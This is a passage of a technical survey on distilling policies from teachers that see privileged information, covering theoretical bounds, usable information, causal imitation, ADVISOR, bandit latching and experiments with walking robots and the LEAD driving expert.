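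The factor of two comes from this averaging. The student in effect draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do in that state. If the most likely state has probability m, the draw matches the true state with probability at least m². The chance of a mismatch is therefore at most 1 − m², which is never more than 2(1 − m). In the code-review example, where m is 0.8, a student that samples its decisions disagrees with the overseer in 32% of cases, below the bound of 40%.

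If a student acts on the wrong beliefs, the bound gains a second term, the sum of the distances between the correct beliefs and the student's. The two terms measure different shortfalls discussed in this report. The decodability error measures what no one could infer from the history, while the second term measures what a particular student fails to infer from it, for instance because it remembers only the last few observations.

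How quickly the decodability error falls depends on whether the hidden state changes predictably. Song and colleagues analyse a task in which each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If each state and action fully determine the next state, the student can work out what old observations imply about the present state. The decodability error then falls exponentially, and the total loss from missing information is of order δ however long the task lasts. Remembering only the last L observations adds at most 2T√S × (8δ)^(L/2) to this loss, where S is the number of states. When δ is 1%, each extra observation remembered shrinks this term by a factor of about 3.5.

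Random changes add uncertainty at every step. In the extreme case, each state is unrelated to the one before, so remembering past observations cannot reduce the student's chance of misreading the current one. Song and colleagues prove that for some tasks of this kind, any student's behaviour differs from the teacher's by an amount that grows in proportion to δT until it reaches its maximum. In the code-review example, this happens when every change has a different customer with unrelated settings. A student with one clue per change gets 20 in every 100 wrong, and it does no better on the hundredth change than on the first. If the settings change only occasionally, old clues gradually go out of date, and the error levels off above zero.

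In such a task, a student may still be able to find the best policy for what it sees, even though it can't match a teacher that sees more. When each state is unrelated to the last, the task is a series of separate one-step problems, which reinforcement learning handles easily. In Song and colleagues' simulations of walking robots, reinforcement learning likewise improved relative to distillation as they added noise to the motors.

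The bound is often too pessimistic, because the student needs to know only the teacher's action, not the exact state. If the overseer blocks a change for any of ten faults, the student doesn't need to know which fault the change has. Song and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the chance of misjudging the state is replaced with the chance that the teacher takes any action other than its most likely one. This chance is one minus the ceiling on agreement from the previous section. If the ceiling averages 99.9% at each of 100 steps, in the situations the ideal copy reaches, the copy loses at most 0.2 of the maximum reward.

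### Why informative observations are not enough

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that a student can still go wrong by copying the teacher when its observations are quite informative. They measure how well observations distinguish hidden states with a number γ, where γ = 1 means the observation reveals the state. For the 80% clue, γ is 0.6, the difference between the chance of a good clue when the tests pass and when they fail.

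For every γ below 1, there is a one-step task with two states, two observations and two actions in which the ideal copy earns less than the best policy available to the student. The shortfall can be arbitrarily close to (1 − γ)/4 of the maximum reward, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.6. Unlimited data, different training situations and switching between the two forms of KL divergence don't help. The code-review task in which approving a faulty change does ten times as much harm is similar. The overseer never has to be cautious, so the student doesn't learn caution from it.

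Cai and colleagues also give a condition that rules this problem out, called the deterministic filter condition. It has two parts:

1. The first observation determines the first hidden state.
2. After that, the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new hidden state.

A student that meets both requirements can work out the state at the first step, use it to work out the state at the second, and so on. For instance, a robot that knows where it starts and whose moves always succeed can track its position without sensors. The condition also covers tasks where each observation can come from only one state, and tasks where the last few observations and actions always reveal the state.

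When the condition holds, engineers can train a teacher that sees the state and separately train a decoder to infer the state. If the probability that the decoder makes any mistake during a T-step task is at most ε, the student's total reward is at most Tε below the teacher's. Cai and colleagues prove that the training data and computing time needed grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a student doesn't need to decode anything that the teacher ignores.

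### Missing information and missing computation

A robot often has to choose its next actions while it is still carrying out earlier ones. In *DelayOPSD* (2026), the student sees only the present and the actions already under way, while the teacher sees what the world will look like when the new actions begin. The paper proves that if what the student sees determines the later observation, the lowest possible loss is zero, so the student can in principle match the teacher exactly. To do so, however, it has to predict the later observation, which may be difficult.

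The answer to a maths problem adds no mutual information, however hard the problem is, because Claude Shannon's information theory, which defines that measure, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. They start with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log f(y | x) that any rule f in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

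I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much less.

Suppose a code change passes the tests exactly when one of two settings in the code is on and the other is off, and all four combinations are equally common. A student that can use any rule can predict the result perfectly from the code, so the code contains one bit of usable information for it. A weaker student that can only convert a weighted sum of the settings into a probability does best under cross-entropy by giving every change a 50% chance of passing, so the code contains no usable information for it. The overseer's test report would add one bit of usable information for the weaker student and none for the stronger one.

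If an engineer adds a third input that shows whether the two settings differ, the weak student can predict every result. In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information in it, but Xu and colleagues point out that processing can increase the usable information. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, an eavesdropper could learn as much from the encrypted message as from the original text, but in practice the eavesdropper learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it.

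*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Under this measure, the output of a pseudorandom number generator counts as unpredictable, although a fixed procedure produces it. A student with limited computing power can therefore be unable to infer a hidden fact even when it follows from the input.

Robert and Qader suggest, as a practical rule, that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. Whether reconstruction is possible depends partly on the student, but some facts are impossible to reconstruct with any amount of computation. For example, in the binary-string task of Feng and colleagues, the teacher acts on a coin toss that the student has not yet made.

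It is easier to show that a hidden fact can be computed from the student's observations than to show that it can't. One model that predicts the fact is enough to show that it can, but when a model fails, a better one might still succeed. Song and colleagues found that their models made persistent errors when predicting the hidden states of simulated robots, but noted that poor models or poor training could partly explain the errors.

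*DOPD* (2026) proposes comparing the teacher and student when both have the privileged information. If a large gap remains between them, the student lacks ability. If the gap is small, the teacher's advantage came mostly from the privileged information. This comparison can't show whether the student lacked information it needed or failed to work out the solution from what it had, because giving the student the solution fixes both problems.

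### Can a more capable student close the gap?

*DemoPSD* (2026) treats as proven the claim by Yang and colleagues that no student can close the gap to a teacher with a reference solution, "regardless of its capacity". To test the claim, one can split the reference solution R into its final answer F and everything else W, such as the choice of method, the notation and the wording. The permanent part of the loss then splits as well:

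I(A;R|Z) = I(A;F|Z) + I(A;W|Z,F).

If the problem has only one correct answer, the first term is zero, and a student that is good enough at maths can remove any loss due to the answer. The second term is usually above zero, because the problem doesn't determine the wording of a worked solution. One author may begin with algebra and another with a diagram, and a teacher that has seen one of these solutions may favour its opening. No student can deduce from a new problem alone which solution the teacher has seen.

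The claim therefore holds for the wording but not for the answer. The remaining loss may have little effect on accuracy, because a student that can't predict which of two valid openings the reference uses can use either one and still reach the right answer.

The training loss doesn't settle whether a student can learn to match its teacher's decisions. Yang and colleagues observed that the divergence between teacher and student soon stopped falling, which could be because the student's input lacked the necessary information or because the student was too weak to work it out. Even a loss of zero would be ambiguous. If each training problem comes with one fixed solution, a large enough student could memorise the solutions word for word and still be unable to match the teacher on new problems.

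Comparing students of different sizes is more informative. Hossain and colleagues took language models' failed attempts at maths problems, cut them off partway through, and had the models continue from there, with and without help.

| Size of model | No help | Final answer only | Full reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37% | 61% | 67% + 10 points = 77% |
| 4 billion parameters | 50% | 59% | 67% |

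When shown the full solution, the smaller model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations and the larger model in 67%. Without help, the larger model did better. Seeing the solution raised the smaller model's success rate by 40 percentage points and the larger model's by 17. Seeing only the final answer raised the smaller model's rate by 23 or 24 points and the larger model's by 9. The larger model had no extra information about the problems, so the smaller model's disadvantage without help was probably due at least partly to a lack of computation. However, each model continued its own failed attempts, and the larger model presumably failed on harder problems, so the comparison is imperfect.

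### Equal results from different decisions

A student that can't match its teacher's decisions may still get equally good results. *DelayOPSD* notes that the lowest possible loss limits how closely the student can match the teacher, but not how often it succeeds, since some actions may work in every likely future. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) examines when copying alone is enough to get the teacher's results.

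Their example uses drone footage of motorway traffic. It shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which drivers also respond to. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1. A student that perfectly copies how often drivers accelerate at given positions and speeds earns 0.5 on average. In this version, no other policy based on the footage would do better, because the right action depends on a coin toss that only the tail light reveals.

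Zhang and colleagues give a test for when copying works. It needs a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second:

1. Delete all arrows that leave the teacher's action. Any remaining connection between the action and the result must come from something that influences both.
2. Look for a set of variables, all visible to the student, that accounts for this connection. Given these variables, the action and the result must be independent in the reduced diagram.
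3. If such a set exists, train the student to copy how often the teacher takes each action given those variables.

The student then gets the same distribution of results as the teacher. In the traffic example, no such set exists because the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If the tail light affected only the driver's action, the student could match the driver's distribution of results by copying, even though the two would often act differently.

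A diagram passes the test, meaning that a suitable set exists, if and only if copying works in every world that fits the diagram. When a diagram fails, copying may still work in some of those worlds, and Zhang and colleagues show how to detect this from the recorded data in some cases. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the test to tasks with several decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for checking it.

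The choice of variables matters because an extra observation can make the student agree with the teacher more often but get worse results. Suppose the code-review overseer releases each approved change on Monday or Tuesday, according to a private calendar. Customers are busy on one of the two days, with equal probability and independently of the calendar. A release goes smoothly if it falls on the quiet day. The overseer doesn't know which day that is, so half of its releases go smoothly. A student that picks the day by tossing a coin agrees with the overseer half the time, and half of its releases also go smoothly.

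Suppose the student also sees a flag that appears if the calendar points to Tuesday, customers are busy on Tuesday, or both. The overseer always chooses Monday when the flag is absent and chooses Tuesday two times out of three when it appears. A student that chooses days at these rates agrees with the overseer 67% of the time, up from 50%, but only 33% of its releases go smoothly. The flag can also mean that Tuesday is busy, so a student that uses it to predict the overseer's choice tends to pick the busy day.

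## Experiments in small artificial worlds

In a small artificial world, an experimenter can change what the teacher sees and leave everything else alone. If the student then does worse, the teacher's extra information is the cause. Such worlds can't show how often the problem arises in practice, because researchers usually build them to contain it. Weihs and colleagues designed several of their worlds to study the imitation gap. Swamy and colleagues had to hide information from the student in a standard set of simulated robots, because the student can otherwise see everything that matters.

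### Teachers with different views

In the corridor task described earlier, which Weihs and colleagues call Lighthouse, a student that copies an all-seeing teacher wanders at random until it nears an end. The researchers also built a two-dimensional version, with a reward in one of the four corners of a square grid. The student sees only the squares within a fixed distance and remembers its last action.

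The experiment varied how far the teacher could see. Each teacher followed the best policy for an agent with a view of 1, 3, 5 or more squares, up to 15, and each student saw as far as its teacher or less far. The student moved around the grid and learned to predict what the teacher would do in each situation the student reached. Weihs and colleagues trained 25 students for each pairing of views and measured each student's average time to reach the reward over 200 episodes.

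Students typically did almost as well as their view allowed when the teacher had the same view, but much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. A likely reason is that a teacher with a longer view turns away from an empty corner before the student can tell that it is empty, so the student learns to turn away from corners it hasn't checked. A teacher with the same view as the student has to search, and the student can learn to search by copying it.

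The students whose view differed most from their teacher's didn't consistently perform worst. Weihs and colleagues suggest that this is because a student's behaviour changes during training, which changes the situations it learns from.

The observations were encoded so that a simple linear function could represent any policy available to the student, so no student was too small for the task. Training could still fail, however. The table gives the share of students that came within 5% of the best possible result in 300,000 steps when teacher and student had the *same* view. With DAgger in this experiment, the teacher acted at first and the student gradually took over.

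| View in squares | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, student always acts | 100% | 72% | 52% | 72% | 68% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| DAgger | 88% | 56% | 24% | 8% | 52% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| ADVISOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No information was missing in any of these runs, so a student's poor performance at a middle distance isn't enough to show that the teacher's extra information was the cause. Students that saw one square provide the clearest evidence, because all 25 succeeded with a teacher that had the same view. When such students do badly with a teacher that sees further, the difference in view is very probably the reason.

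### How ADVISOR mixes imitation and reward

ADVISOR, which has the student learn from reward where it can't reproduce the teacher's choice, needs some way to recognise such situations during training. It uses a second, auxiliary student, which sees what the main student sees and only ever learns by imitation:

1. The main student acts for a while (100 steps at a time in the grid worlds), and the program records its observations and rewards.
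2. The teacher gives its action probabilities for each situation the student got into.
3. The auxiliary student predicts the teacher's action in the same situations.
4. The program computes the KL divergence d between the teacher's probabilities and the auxiliary student's, and converts it into a weight w = e^(−αd). The weight is 1 if the two agree exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The constant α sets how fast it falls.
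5. The main student's loss is w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward-learning loss).
6. The program updates both students and starts again.

The main student couldn't replace the auxiliary student. The main student may depart from the teacher because doing so earns more reward, so their disagreement doesn't show that copying is impossible.

If the teacher always takes one particular action, the weight is p^α, where p is the probability that the auxiliary student gives to that action. With α = 4, a probability of 99% gives a weight of 0.96, so the student learns almost entirely by imitation. When the student first chooses a door in the four-door version of Poisoned Doors, the best possible prediction is 1/3. The weight is then 0.01, and the student learns almost entirely from reward.

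One weakness of this formula is that it can give different weights to two cases that look identical to the student. In the code-review example, the auxiliary student predicts approval with probability 0.8 after a good clue. The weight on imitation is then 0.41 if the tests passed and 0.002 if they failed. Nearly all the remaining imitation therefore comes from changes the overseer approved, which pushes the student to approve every change with a good clue. The reward term has to counteract this if faulty changes do serious harm.

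Weihs and colleagues recognise that weights can differ in this way and propose averaging d over all the cases that look alike. They leave a full evaluation to later work. With a perfect auxiliary student, this average equals the loss that no training can remove. In the example, averaging would give both kinds of change a weight of 0.14.

A low weight also doesn't prove that information is missing. The auxiliary student may be too weak to work out the teacher's choice, or may not have learned to do so yet. ADVISOR shifts to learning from reward in all of these cases. Ideally, Weihs and colleagues would use the auxiliary student as it will be at the end of training. They suggest forecasting its progress, though this would make the method much more complicated.

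### ADVISOR against other training methods

Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods in Poisoned Doors and eight grid worlds. They ran each method 50 times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and estimated the best score an engineer could expect from ten tries. This protects against the common bias of researchers tuning their own method more carefully than the others.

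In the basic lava world, the student must cross a 25 × 25 grid with ten rivers of lava, and one step into lava ends the episode. The student sees a 7 × 7 patch, while the teacher knows the whole map and takes the shortest path. Two harder variants use a smaller grid. In one, the teacher gives random advice near the goal. In the other, the student sees nothing until it uses a light switch, which the teacher never does because it doesn't need the light. The last column shows a dark world with walls instead of lava. A perfect score is 1 in the grid worlds, and 1 is also the best a student can do in Poisoned Doors.

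| Training method | Poisoned Doors | Lava | Lava, faulty teacher | Dark lava | Dark walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, teacher acts | −0.62 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Imitation, student acts | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fixed mixture of imitation and reward, student acts | −0.59 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, teacher acts, then reward | −0.50 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.10 |
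| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ADVISOR on recorded demonstrations, plus reward | 0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 |

The imitators' scores in Poisoned Doors are close to the −0.67 that the averaging proof predicts. ADVISOR probably needed both of its signals to score perfectly, using reward to learn which door to choose and the teacher to learn how to open it. The lock on door 1 has a ten-digit code with three options per digit, which makes 59,049 possible codes. Training allows only about 27,000 full attempts, so a student would need luck to find the code by guessing. But the code is the same in every episode, so a student that has chosen door 1 can easily learn it by copying the teacher.

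The dark lava task has the same structure. A student without light must take an action that the teacher never takes, and then needs the teacher's help to get across. Imitation alone scores 0, and so does reward alone, because a beginner hardly ever reaches the goal by luck. The fixed mixture of the two also scores 0, which suggests that the gain comes from changing the weights case by case.

ADVISOR scored only 0.18 in the basic lava world. Imitation also did badly there when the student acted for itself, probably because a beginner steps into lava almost at once and so rarely sees the far side of the map. Imitation reached 0.88 when the student learned from the teacher's own crossings, which shows that a student with a 7 × 7 view can copy most of the route of a teacher that sees the whole map.

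Adding recorded demonstrations raises ADVISOR's score to 0.96 in that world but makes it fail in Poisoned Doors and in the dark. Weihs and colleagues' main results table gives the score of the best of four ADVISOR variants for each world, and on that basis ADVISOR equals or beats every competing method. An engineer with a new task would have to find out which variant works best for it.

They also tested ADVISOR in realistic 3D simulations of homes, where the teacher knows the floor plan and the student has a camera. These are the rates at which students reached their targets after full training:

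| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Fixed mixture | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to given coordinates | 79% | 77% | 78% | 88% |
| Find a named kind of object | 32% | 14% | 20% | 30% |

In the second task, the student has to search the home for an object whose position the teacher already knows. Imitation did much worse than reward. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR was at 23% and reward alone at 11%, but reward alone had caught up by the end, so at least in that task, ADVISOR mainly saved training time.

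### A threshold in a game with five arms

Swamy and colleagues observed latching, where a student keeps repeating its own early choice, in a simple task called a bandit. In each episode, the player repeatedly picks one of five options, or arms. One arm, chosen at random, is correct for the whole episode. The teacher knows which one it is and usually picks it. After each pull, the student sees a plus or minus sign for whether the arm was correct, but the sign is sometimes wrong.

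They compared an off-policy and an on-policy student over 2,000 pulls, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Neither was a trained network. Both used Bayes' rule with the game's true probabilities, so neither could fail because it was too small or had too little data. They differed only in how they computed the probability that arm c is correct:

- **Off-policy:** multiply, over all past pulls, (the probability that the *teacher* would pull that arm if c were correct) × (the probability of the sign that followed).
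- **On-policy:** multiply only the probabilities of the signs.

Each student then acted as the teacher would, averaged over its current beliefs about c.

The on-policy student matched the teacher whenever the signs carried any information. The off-policy student matched it only for some combinations of teacher accuracy and sign accuracy, with a sharp boundary between success and failure. Where it failed, it settled on an arm at random, so it was right in one episode out of five even after 2,000 pulls.

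Comparing the two kinds of evidence gives an estimate of where the boundary lies. Suppose the teacher picks the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, while the signs are right 80% of the time. Each time the off-policy student repeats a wrong arm, the first factor multiplies the odds on that arm, relative to any other, by 0.9/0.025 = 36. The sign divides those odds by 4 in 80% of cases and multiplies them by 4 in the rest. Over many pulls, this amounts to dividing the odds by about 2.3 per pull. The student therefore becomes more confident in the wrong arm with every pull, even though most of the signs are negative.

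To outweigh this teacher's pulls, the signs would have to be right about 97% of the time, allowing for the 10% of pulls that go to other arms. If the teacher were right only 60% of the time, about 86% would be enough. So a more reliable teacher can be harder to copy off-policy. Swamy and colleagues found that the off-policy student succeeded in more settings when the teacher made more mistakes. They point out that a careless teacher's behaviour is closer to random, so its records cover more of the situations the student will get into.

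Swamy and colleagues credit both the game and the term "self-delusion" to Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, who described the failure in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In causal theory, the student's own action is an intervention. The student chose it without knowing the hidden fact, so it can learn something new only from what happens afterwards.

A student that has a memory but learned only from the teacher's own walks would also latch in the Lighthouse corridor, because every one of those walks continues in the direction of its first step. The student would choose its first direction at random and keep walking to that end of the corridor. Half the time it would reach the wrong end, where it has no example of the teacher turning back.

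Swamy and colleagues then looked for this effect in simulated running robots. In one test, the teacher knew a target speed, and the student saw only whether it was currently running too fast or too slow. In another, the students did not see the target until step 200. Giving students a memory of the last five steps sharply lowered the average reward of those trained by behaviour cloning (off-policy). Those trained with DAgger (on-policy) had no such sharp drop, and the memory eventually helped them predict the teacher's actions more accurately.

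This result fits the bandit result but is weaker evidence. In the first test, the behaviour-cloning students learned from 25 recorded runs, while DAgger added nine rounds of 20 runs each. Another possible reason that students with more inputs did worse is that, with so little data, they learned accidental patterns in the recordings.

### Other remedies

ADVISOR leaves the teacher unchanged and uses reward to fill in what the teacher can't show. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach. It calls a teacher "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it earn more reward than any policy available to the student. The student can then realistically aim only for the best policy given what it can see, and the paper sets out conditions that a teacher must meet for its advice alone to lead the student to that policy. The teacher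 in Poisoned Doors doesn't meet any such conditions, because it never favours the safe door.

Walsman and colleagues propose ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower) for teachers that don't meet the conditions. The method also uses rewards from the environment. They report that it did better than several strong alternatives in grid worlds from the same family as the lava tasks and in ViZDoom, a set of 3D worlds based on the game Doom.

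Another approach is to change the teacher. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) does this for POMDPs, which are tasks where an agent sees only part of the situation. Weihs and colleagues describe the method as training teacher and student together, so that the teacher adapts to the student. In Poisoned Doors, an adapted teacher ought to demonstrate the locked door, because a student that copies the usual demonstrations loses points.

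The Lighthouse results support this idea indirectly, because the teachers that had the same view as the student produced the best students. But the method requires a trainable teacher. Weihs and colleagues couldn't use it because their teachers were fixed, and neither could a company whose overseer is a set of hidden tests.

All of these methods need a reward signal during training, except perhaps where a teacher meets Walsman and colleagues' conditions. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) try to do without a reward signal. They give the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people, who can feel whether a fruit is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch should turn a doubtful fruit around to look at all sides, but nobody ever demonstrates that.

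The main test is a variant of a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points. The student can listen for the tiger, but loses 1 point each time. The teacher knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. A student that copies the teacher doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, before any discount for delay. If listening always reveals the tiger, a student that listens first scores about 9.

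Vuorio and colleagues' method, called BIG, gets the student to listen in three stages:

1. It infers rewards from the demonstrations by looking for rewards that would make the teacher's behaviour the best choice. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrations show that the teacher wants the gold, but they can't show what listening costs.
2. An engineer lists the actions that the student may use to explore and gives a rough estimate of their value, as a fraction k of the highest reward. In the puzzle, the true value is k = −0.1.
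3. The method computes the policy with the highest expected reward for a student that starts out unsure where the tiger is and updates its beliefs as it listens.

The second-stage estimate of the penalty for listening can be very inaccurate and still work. With perfect hearing and no discount for delay, listening once before choosing a door scores better on average than choosing at random, as long as the penalty is less than 55 points. An engineer who guessed 50 points instead of 1 would still get a student that listens before it opens a door.

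Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Students listened more and found the gold more often as k approached 1, but at k = 1, where exploring is worth as much as the gold, they listened forever. In a larger maze that the student saw as an image, middle values of k led to about as much exploration as hand-written rewards did. Without an estimate, the student began by choosing a door at random.

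Another experiment shows that hidden information can also mislead a student about the teacher's preferences. The teacher prefers a route with no penalty but takes one with a penalty when the first is closed, as it is in 90% of episodes. A student that ignores whether the first route is open infers that the teacher likes the route it usually takes. When Vuorio and colleagues had the method infer from each demonstration whether the first route was open, the resulting policy did as well as one trained on the true rewards.

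Instead of a reward signal, BIG needs a simulator in which the hidden fact varies as it will in use, and a list of the actions that are safe to explore with. In these experiments, the researchers also gave it the correct rule for updating beliefs about the hidden fact. A student in a less artificial world would have to learn this rule. They compared BIG mainly with versions of itself that each lacked one part, because most rival methods require rewards or access to what the teacher sees.

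## Experiments with robots and simulated driving

Copying a better-informed teacher became a standard method in robotics largely because it worked on walking robots. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain*, trained a four-legged robot to cross rough natural ground without cameras. In simulation, the teacher knew the terrain and the friction under the robot's feet, while the student had only the sensors in the robot's body. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the student estimates a summary of the hidden facts from its recent sensor readings and imitates the teacher's actions.

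*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) splits the controller into a base policy and an adaptation module, which estimates the hidden conditions from the robot's recent motion. The researchers trained both parts entirely in simulation and ran them on a real A1 robot without further tuning. The robot walked over rocks, sand, long grass and stairs, and they report that it adapted to new conditions in fractions of a second.

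These tasks probably suit the method because the robot's recent history soon reveals the hidden facts. For example, a foot slips on slippery ground, and a heavy load changes how the legs move. Later robotics projects used other hidden facts as the privileged information, and *PA-LOCO* (2024) describes one that used motor failures.

### Simulated bodies with noisy motors

Song and colleagues tested when copying a teacher works better than reinforcement learning. They used a simulated two-legged walker that has to run, and a simulated dog and humanoid that have to walk. The teacher received the body's full state, while the student received only the last three camera images. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with the same input as the student.

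Three images leave out some of the information available to the teacher. When Song and colleagues trained models to predict the body's state from images, the models predicted joint angles well but not the speeds at which limbs rotated. On a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, the error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle. Errors were also larger in the first steps of a run, before the body had settled into a regular movement.

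Even so, DAgger got the best results on all three bodies when the motors worked perfectly. It also needed less computing time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning did about as well as DAgger on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid.

Song and colleagues then varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps, scaling the rewards to keep the highest possible total the same. The shortfall grew strongly with length for the behaviour-cloning students, and less for the DAgger students. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little growth when the student *could* represent the teacher's policy exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that errors build up mainly because the student can't reproduce the teacher's policy from images, and less because it has too few demonstrations.

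Next they added random noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning's lead over DAgger generally grew. Seeing more images did not help students copy the teacher better. It sometimes improved reinforcement learning, but training took longer. This fits the decodability bound described earlier, since random disturbances make old images outdated.

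Another measurement fits the theory less well. Song and colleagues compared models that estimated the state from two to five images with a model that saw ten. A large difference should mean that a policy misses a lot when it sees only a few images, and that reinforcement learning struggles. But reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible result on the dog, where the difference was largest. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the models only roughly approximated what an ideal observer could infer. Still, an engineer couldn't have used this measurement to choose a training method.

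### When a noisier teacher is better to copy

Song and colleagues also found that a student can do better with a teacher trained under conditions different from the student's own. They trained teachers with motor noise from 0.1 to 0.5, then had students copy each one with the noise set to 0.2. Students of some teachers trained with more noise earned more reward than students of the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog.

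They propose one way this could happen, illustrated here with a simplified example. Suppose a foot can safely land between 0 and 10 cm ahead in one situation, and between 2 and 12 cm ahead in another that looks the same to the student. A teacher with perfect motors might step 0 cm in the first and 12 cm in the second. If its motors can be off by up to 5 cm, it has to aim for the middle of each range, at 5 cm and 7 cm. With either teacher, a student trained with squared error learns to step 6 cm in both situations. That is 6 cm from the precise teacher's choice but only 1 cm from the noisy teacher's.

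The noisier teacher has less use for its privileged information, because the same action is nearly right in both situations. Consistent with this explanation, students could generally predict the better teachers' actions more accurately. But Song and colleagues don't claim that noise always helps. With too much noise, no step may be safe, and the teacher's choices may again differ sharply between similar situations. When the student's motors had no noise, the teacher trained without noise was best.

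### LEAD: limiting what the driving expert sees

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, argue that better experts no longer produce better students in driving simulation, because students have levelled off well below experts that already drive well. They set out to make the expert easier to copy rather than better at driving.

The expert in Nguyen and colleagues' study was PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that reads the exact positions and motions of other road users from the CARLA simulator. The student, TransFuser++, had cameras and a laser scanner. The researchers identified three mismatches between the expert and the student.

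They call one *visibility asymmetry*. For example, the expert might brake for a pedestrian the student's camera can't see. The researchers removed road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view from the expert's input, and took weather and time of day into account. The student sees speed limit signs only now and then, so the new expert drives no faster than the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby traffic.

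*Uncertainty asymmetry* arises because the expert knows exactly how fast everyone is moving, while the student judges speed from its sensors. The expert can therefore pass close to another car without hitting it, but the student may not be able to. The new expert brakes near visible hazards even if it doesn't predict a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns at a junction.

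*Intent asymmetry* is a difference in what the expert and the student know about the route. The expert follows a detailed path, but the student receives a single target point ahead, which may not show whether the student should change lanes first. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by changing the student.

They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. Each row in the table below adds one change to the previous row.

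| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and student | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited in visibility and certainty | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Student's network uses the target point earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Student receives three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Only the first change concerns the expert. For that comparison, Nguyen and colleagues kept the student's network and the amount of data the same, and averaged the results of three training runs. The gain is much larger on the long routes, probably because infractions accumulate. If each infraction cut the score by 30%, one would leave 70% of it and four would leave 24%.

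The expert's own driving score stayed at 73 on Longest6 v2 and fell slightly on Bench2Drive, from 97.0 to 96.8. On Longest6 v2, the new expert completed 93% of the distance, while the old one completed all of it, so the new one must have committed fewer or less serious infractions to reach the same score. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes finished without any infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%.

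It is hard to tell how much of the student's 11-point gain came from removing hidden information, because the experiment doesn't separate the visibility changes from the uncertainty changes. Several of the uncertainty changes simply make the expert more careful. A student that learns to slow down in heavy rain may have fewer accidents even if it copies the expert no more accurately than before.

The next row of the table shows the effect of changing the student's network while giving it the same information. The old network processed the scene first and added the target point near the end, in a small component that had little capacity to combine the two. The student often steered straight for the target, even when traffic or an obstacle was in the way. Removing that component and entering the target point alongside the scene added 6.6 points on the long routes and 2.3 on the short ones.

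The three route points (the previous, current and next targets) do give the student more information. They added 1.4 and 2.0 points, although the gain on the long routes was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a final version on 73 hours of driving instead of 40, with more sensors, including radar, and a larger vision network. It scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive, fairly close to the expert. The student still fell far short on a harder test in a separate town, where routes averaged 12 km. On a version of the score adjusted for distance, it got 4.0 if it had never trained in that town and 14.7 if it had, while PDM-Lite got 58.5. Unfamiliar streets therefore explain about 11 points of the difference, but not the other 44.

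Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to behaviour cloning, and they suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

### Penalising a teacher for being hard to copy

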